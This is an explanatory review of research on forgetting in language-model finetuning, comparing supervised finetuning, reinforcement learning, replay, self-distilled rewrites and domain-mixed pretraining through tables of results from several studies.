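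In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues found that SFT also causes less forgetting when its data are approximately on-policy. Because the loss is still the ordinary SFT loss, this suggests that some of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from its data. When researchers filter a model's own responses for correctness, the difficulty of the remaining examples is a possible confound.

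Nie found that how far a model drifts from its base during finetuning does not always predict how much it forgets. Nie finetuned Qwen3-0.6B-Base for school mathematics and measured how far the finetuned model's text had drifted from the base model's. The drift scores below are multiplied by 1,000.

| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% | – |
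| Mild SFT | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% | 9.6 |
| Aggressive SFT | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% | 10.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.2% | 29.0% | 44.2% | 11.0 |
| On-policy distillation from the aggressive SFT model | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% | 10.9 |
| On-policy distillation from the mild SFT model | 51.2% | 29.0% | 43.4% | 14.7 |

Mild supervised finetuning (SFT) improved the model's mathematics more than reinforcement learning did, with almost no forgetting. Aggressive SFT, with five epochs and a high learning rate, made the model worse at everything tested, including mathematics. Both SFT runs used off-policy data for the same task, so the difference between them probably comes from the training settings.

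Aggressive SFT and reinforcement learning had nearly the same drift but very different amounts of forgetting. This counts against using a single measure of distance as a general predictor of forgetting. It is not a strong test of *RL's Razor*, though, because Nie's study measures drift by comparing the words in generated text, not by KL divergence on the new task. It also covers only one small model.

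In on-policy distillation, where the teacher continues text that the student has begun, the student of the aggressively finetuned model did better than its teacher on all three tests. Nie attributes this to the teacher's guidance still being useful at points the student reached by itself, even though the teacher's own full responses had become worse. Starting from the student's own text did not always protect it, however, and its GSM8K score collapsed to 4.0% when the teacher supplied only its predictions for the next token.

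### Forgetting less by learning less

Training a model on random samples of its own output teaches it nothing on average. The SFT gradient for a token is p − e, and when the targets e are sampled from the model, their average is p, so the gradient averages zero. In the Toledo example, the model would train on "Belmopan" half the time and on each of the other two answers a quarter of the time, and the updates would cancel out on average. On-policy data therefore change a model only through filtering, rewards or a teacher's corrections. A fair comparison of training methods has to measure how much each makes the model forget for the same amount of learning.

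In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) finetuned three instruction-tuned models on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and on general benchmarks such as MMLU. The table gives the change in each average score, in points. The last three rows show results for supervised finetuning (SFT) on rewritten solutions.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B: maths | Llama 3.2 1B: general | Llama 3.2 3B: maths | Llama 3.2 3B: general | Mistral 7B: maths | Mistral 7B: general |
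|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the original solutions | +3.0 | −4.7 | +2.9 | −8.0 | +4.8 | −7.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.9 | −2.0 | +2.9 | −4.3 |
| Self-distilled rewrites | +1.4 | −3.5 | +0.9 | −4.9 | +3.2 | −5.2 |
| Rewrites only where the model fails | +0.5 | −2.9 | +1.4 | −4.8 | +4.0 | −6.1 |
| Rewrites by a trained rewriter | +2.7 | −1.4 | +2.2 | −2.0 | +5.9 | −3.0 |

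Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than SFT in all three models, but it also improved their mathematics less. For each point gained in mathematics, the three models lost 1.6, 2.7 and 1.6 points of general ability with SFT, and 3.2, 2.2 and 1.4 with reinforcement learning. By this rough measure, neither method is clearly better. The ratio is unreliable when the gain is as small as half a point, and forgetting need not grow in proportion to learning. A stricter test would stop SFT early, when its gain in mathematics matched that of reinforcement learning, and then compare the losses in general ability.

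### Correct answers in an unfamiliar style

Liang and colleagues asked whether style alone can cause forgetting when every training answer is correct. They studied a small mathematical model that answers each prompt with one token. Every prompt has two possible answers, such as yes and no, and each answer has M equally good wordings. All tasks share one rule for the right answer but differ in their typical prompts and in the wording the teacher prefers.

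SFT and reinforcement learning push the model towards the right answer in the same direction. SFT also teaches it the teacher's favourite wording. If the model starts with no favourite, the average SFT step changes the weights for wording a by

(η / 2) × [teacher's share of a − 1/M] × average prompt of the new task

This leaves out the part of the change along the direction that determines the right answer. The preference for a wording therefore depends on whatever is typical of the new prompts, and carries over to old prompts that resemble them.

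An invented example shows how this can produce a wrong answer. A teacher always words "yes" the same way but spreads "no" evenly over six wordings. On an old prompt where "no" is right, the model might give "no" a total probability of 0.60, or 0.10 per wording. If its most likely wording of "yes" has a probability of 0.30, that is the most likely single token, so the model answers yes.

Liang and colleagues prove that SFT can cause such errors on a task the model had already mastered. Reinforcement learning causes none in the same idealised setting, because it rewards every correct wording equally. In simulations with averaged updates, the gap between the two methods disappeared when the teachers did not favour any one wording. This supports the idea that training data can do harm by differing from the model's own answers in style, even when it is equally correct.

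The proof applies only to a model that starts with no preference among wordings, which is not true of a pretrained language model. The errors also disappear if SFT continues for long enough. The researchers did not train a language model, so they have shown a possible mechanism for forgetting but not how much real forgetting it explains.

### Forgetting in on-policy reinforcement learning

On-policy training can also make a model lose abilities. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) tracked individual questions during reinforcement learning. If a model's success rate on a question rises from 20% to 90% and then falls to 50%, they call the 70-point rise attained gain and the 40-point fall unrecovered loss. An ordinary accuracy score would show only the net gain of 30 points.

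They compared standard reinforcement learning with a version that also trains on correct solutions from earlier in the run, which they call replay. The last column gives the share of questions the model solves at least once in 64 attempts.

| Task and model | Method | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Final accuracy | Solved in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base | Standard | 28.2 | 17.5 | 34.4% | 68.8% |
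| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base | Replay | 22.1 | 4.5 | 41.3% | 75.5% |
| Programming, Llama 3.2 3B | Standard | 45.8 | 9.1 | 60.5% | 69.8% |
| Programming, Llama 3.2 3B | Replay | 42.4 | 6.6 | 59.6% | 77.9% |
| Number puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | Standard | 31.5 | 0.2 | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| Number puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | Replay | 59.9 | 1.7 | 58.6% | 59.4% |

Under standard training, the 8-billion-parameter model lost well over half of its gains in mathematics. Replay reduced unrecovered loss in seven of the eight settings. The exception was the number puzzles, where the model given standard training stopped learning early and so had few gains to lose.

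The model loses abilities because it trains on its own attempts. Each update depends on how the rewards for its attempts at a question compare, so once every attempt fails and gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. It can then recover the ability only through progress on other questions or by replaying an old solution.

To isolate the effect of order, Shen and colleagues collected the above-average responses from reinforcement learning runs and used them for SFT. They trained one model on the responses in their original order and another on the same responses in random order. Unrecovered loss was higher with the original order in all six settings. For Llama 3.2 3B on programming, it was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the random order. The quality, difficulty, style and amount of data were the same, so the order must have caused the difference.

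These results do not fit well with the simple hypothesis that data closer to the model does less harm. In the original order, each batch came from a model at a similar stage of training, so it was probably closer to the current model than a random batch. Replay also adds older solutions, which are less on-policy than new ones. In both cases, the data probably further from the current model protected it better. A KL penalty, which limits distance directly, did not reliably prevent collapse at high learning rates, while replay did.

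Shen and colleagues measured forgetting only within the subject they trained on, so their results don't contradict the finding that reinforcement learning preserves other abilities better than SFT.

### Rewriting responses in the model's own style

Developers can reword an off-policy dataset so that it is closer to what the model would write. In the simplest method, the model receives a question with its reference solution and rewrites the solution in its own words. Training on these self-distilled rewrites reduced forgetting in experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues, but it also cut the gain in mathematics by a third to two-thirds.

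The researchers blame the prompt used for rewriting. A model that has just read the reference solution may write text that it would be unlikely to write after seeing the question alone, and SFT then trains it to write that text given only the question. Wang, Li and colleagues likewise found that rewriting a strong model's response reduced consistency more than continuing from its first few tokens did.

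Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore trained a rewriter with reinforcement learning:

1. A copy of the model with small added LoRA matrices writes several versions of each reference solution.
2. A program checks the final answer, and another language model checks the reasoning. A version that fails either check gets no reward.
3. The remaining versions earn more reward if the original model finds them likely given only the question, and if they differ in meaning from the other versions.
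4. After training, the rewriter goes through the finetuning dataset. Where its version fails the checks, the original solution stays.
5. The original model trains on the result with ordinary SFT.

SFT on these rewrites lowered general ability by 1.4 to 3.0 points, compared with 4.7 to 8.0 for the original solutions, and most of the gain in mathematics remained. For Mistral 7B, the gain was larger than with the originals. Because the questions and final answers stayed the same, this is some of the best evidence that data closer to the model do less harm. However, the rewrites may also have been of higher quality, since the checks removed faulty reasoning from them. The rewriter also learned from 50,000 additional problems, so the method used more data than ordinary SFT.

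Rewriting requires answers that a program or another model can check. Solutions that the rewriter can't reproduce stay in their original form, and these may be the ones furthest from the model. Rewriting can also remove the unusual method that an example was included to teach. And if a model has never learned where Benedict is, putting the answer in the model's own style doesn't make the fact any less new to it.

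*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), as described by Liang and colleagues, uses a newer form of self-distillation that does not rely on fixed responses. The student writes its own responses, and a teacher that has a demonstration in its prompt corrects them with its predictions. This reduced forgetting while the student learned new skills, without a separate reward. The method presumably depends on how well the teacher can use the demonstration in its prompt, so it is less suited to skills that take many examples to learn. Unlike ordinary SFT, it also has to generate new responses throughout training.

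### Adding the domain to pretraining

A developer can also bring the model closer to the data, by mixing a small share of the specialist text into pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* tested this on music, chemistry and mathematical proofs, using models with 1 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. Each specialist dataset had about 300 million tokens, so a share of 2% meant going over it about 13 times during pretraining.

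This comparison is a useful test of the distance hypothesis because both kinds of model are finetuned on the same data. The model with specialist text in its pretraining forgot less general text during finetuning, although both had been about equally good at it beforehand. The specialised model had also seen the domain data many more times, but *The Finetuner's Fallacy* reports that the ordinary model was still behind after the researchers tuned its number of epochs, learning rate and warm-up.

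The specialised model finetuned without replay did better than the ordinary model finetuned with 10% replay, meaning general text mixed into the finetuning data. On music, it matched the ordinary model's best result with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. On mathematical proofs, it outperformed an ordinary model three times its size, but on chemistry it closed only 23% of the gap to the larger model.

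The controlled experiment on translation into Japanese varied how far the finetuning data was from pretraining by changing the share of Japanese in the general pretraining text. As that share fell from 10% to 0.1%, the benefit of adding the finetuning data to pretraining rose from about 2% to about 5% of the final loss, and then levelled off. Early exposure therefore helped most when the base model would otherwise have known the least Japanese. The experiment measured loss on the target task, so it does not show that forgetting also grew with distance.

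The main drawback is that the developer must control pretraining and know the domain in advance. A company that starts from a finished open model cannot use the method without paying for at least some further pretraining. The best share of specialist text depends on the length of the run. A share of 10% worked best for runs below 30 billion tokens, but by 50 billion repeating the specialist text had begun to do harm, and beyond 240 billion the best share was 2%. This much repetition could also cause the model to memorise the text verbatim, which matters if the text is private.
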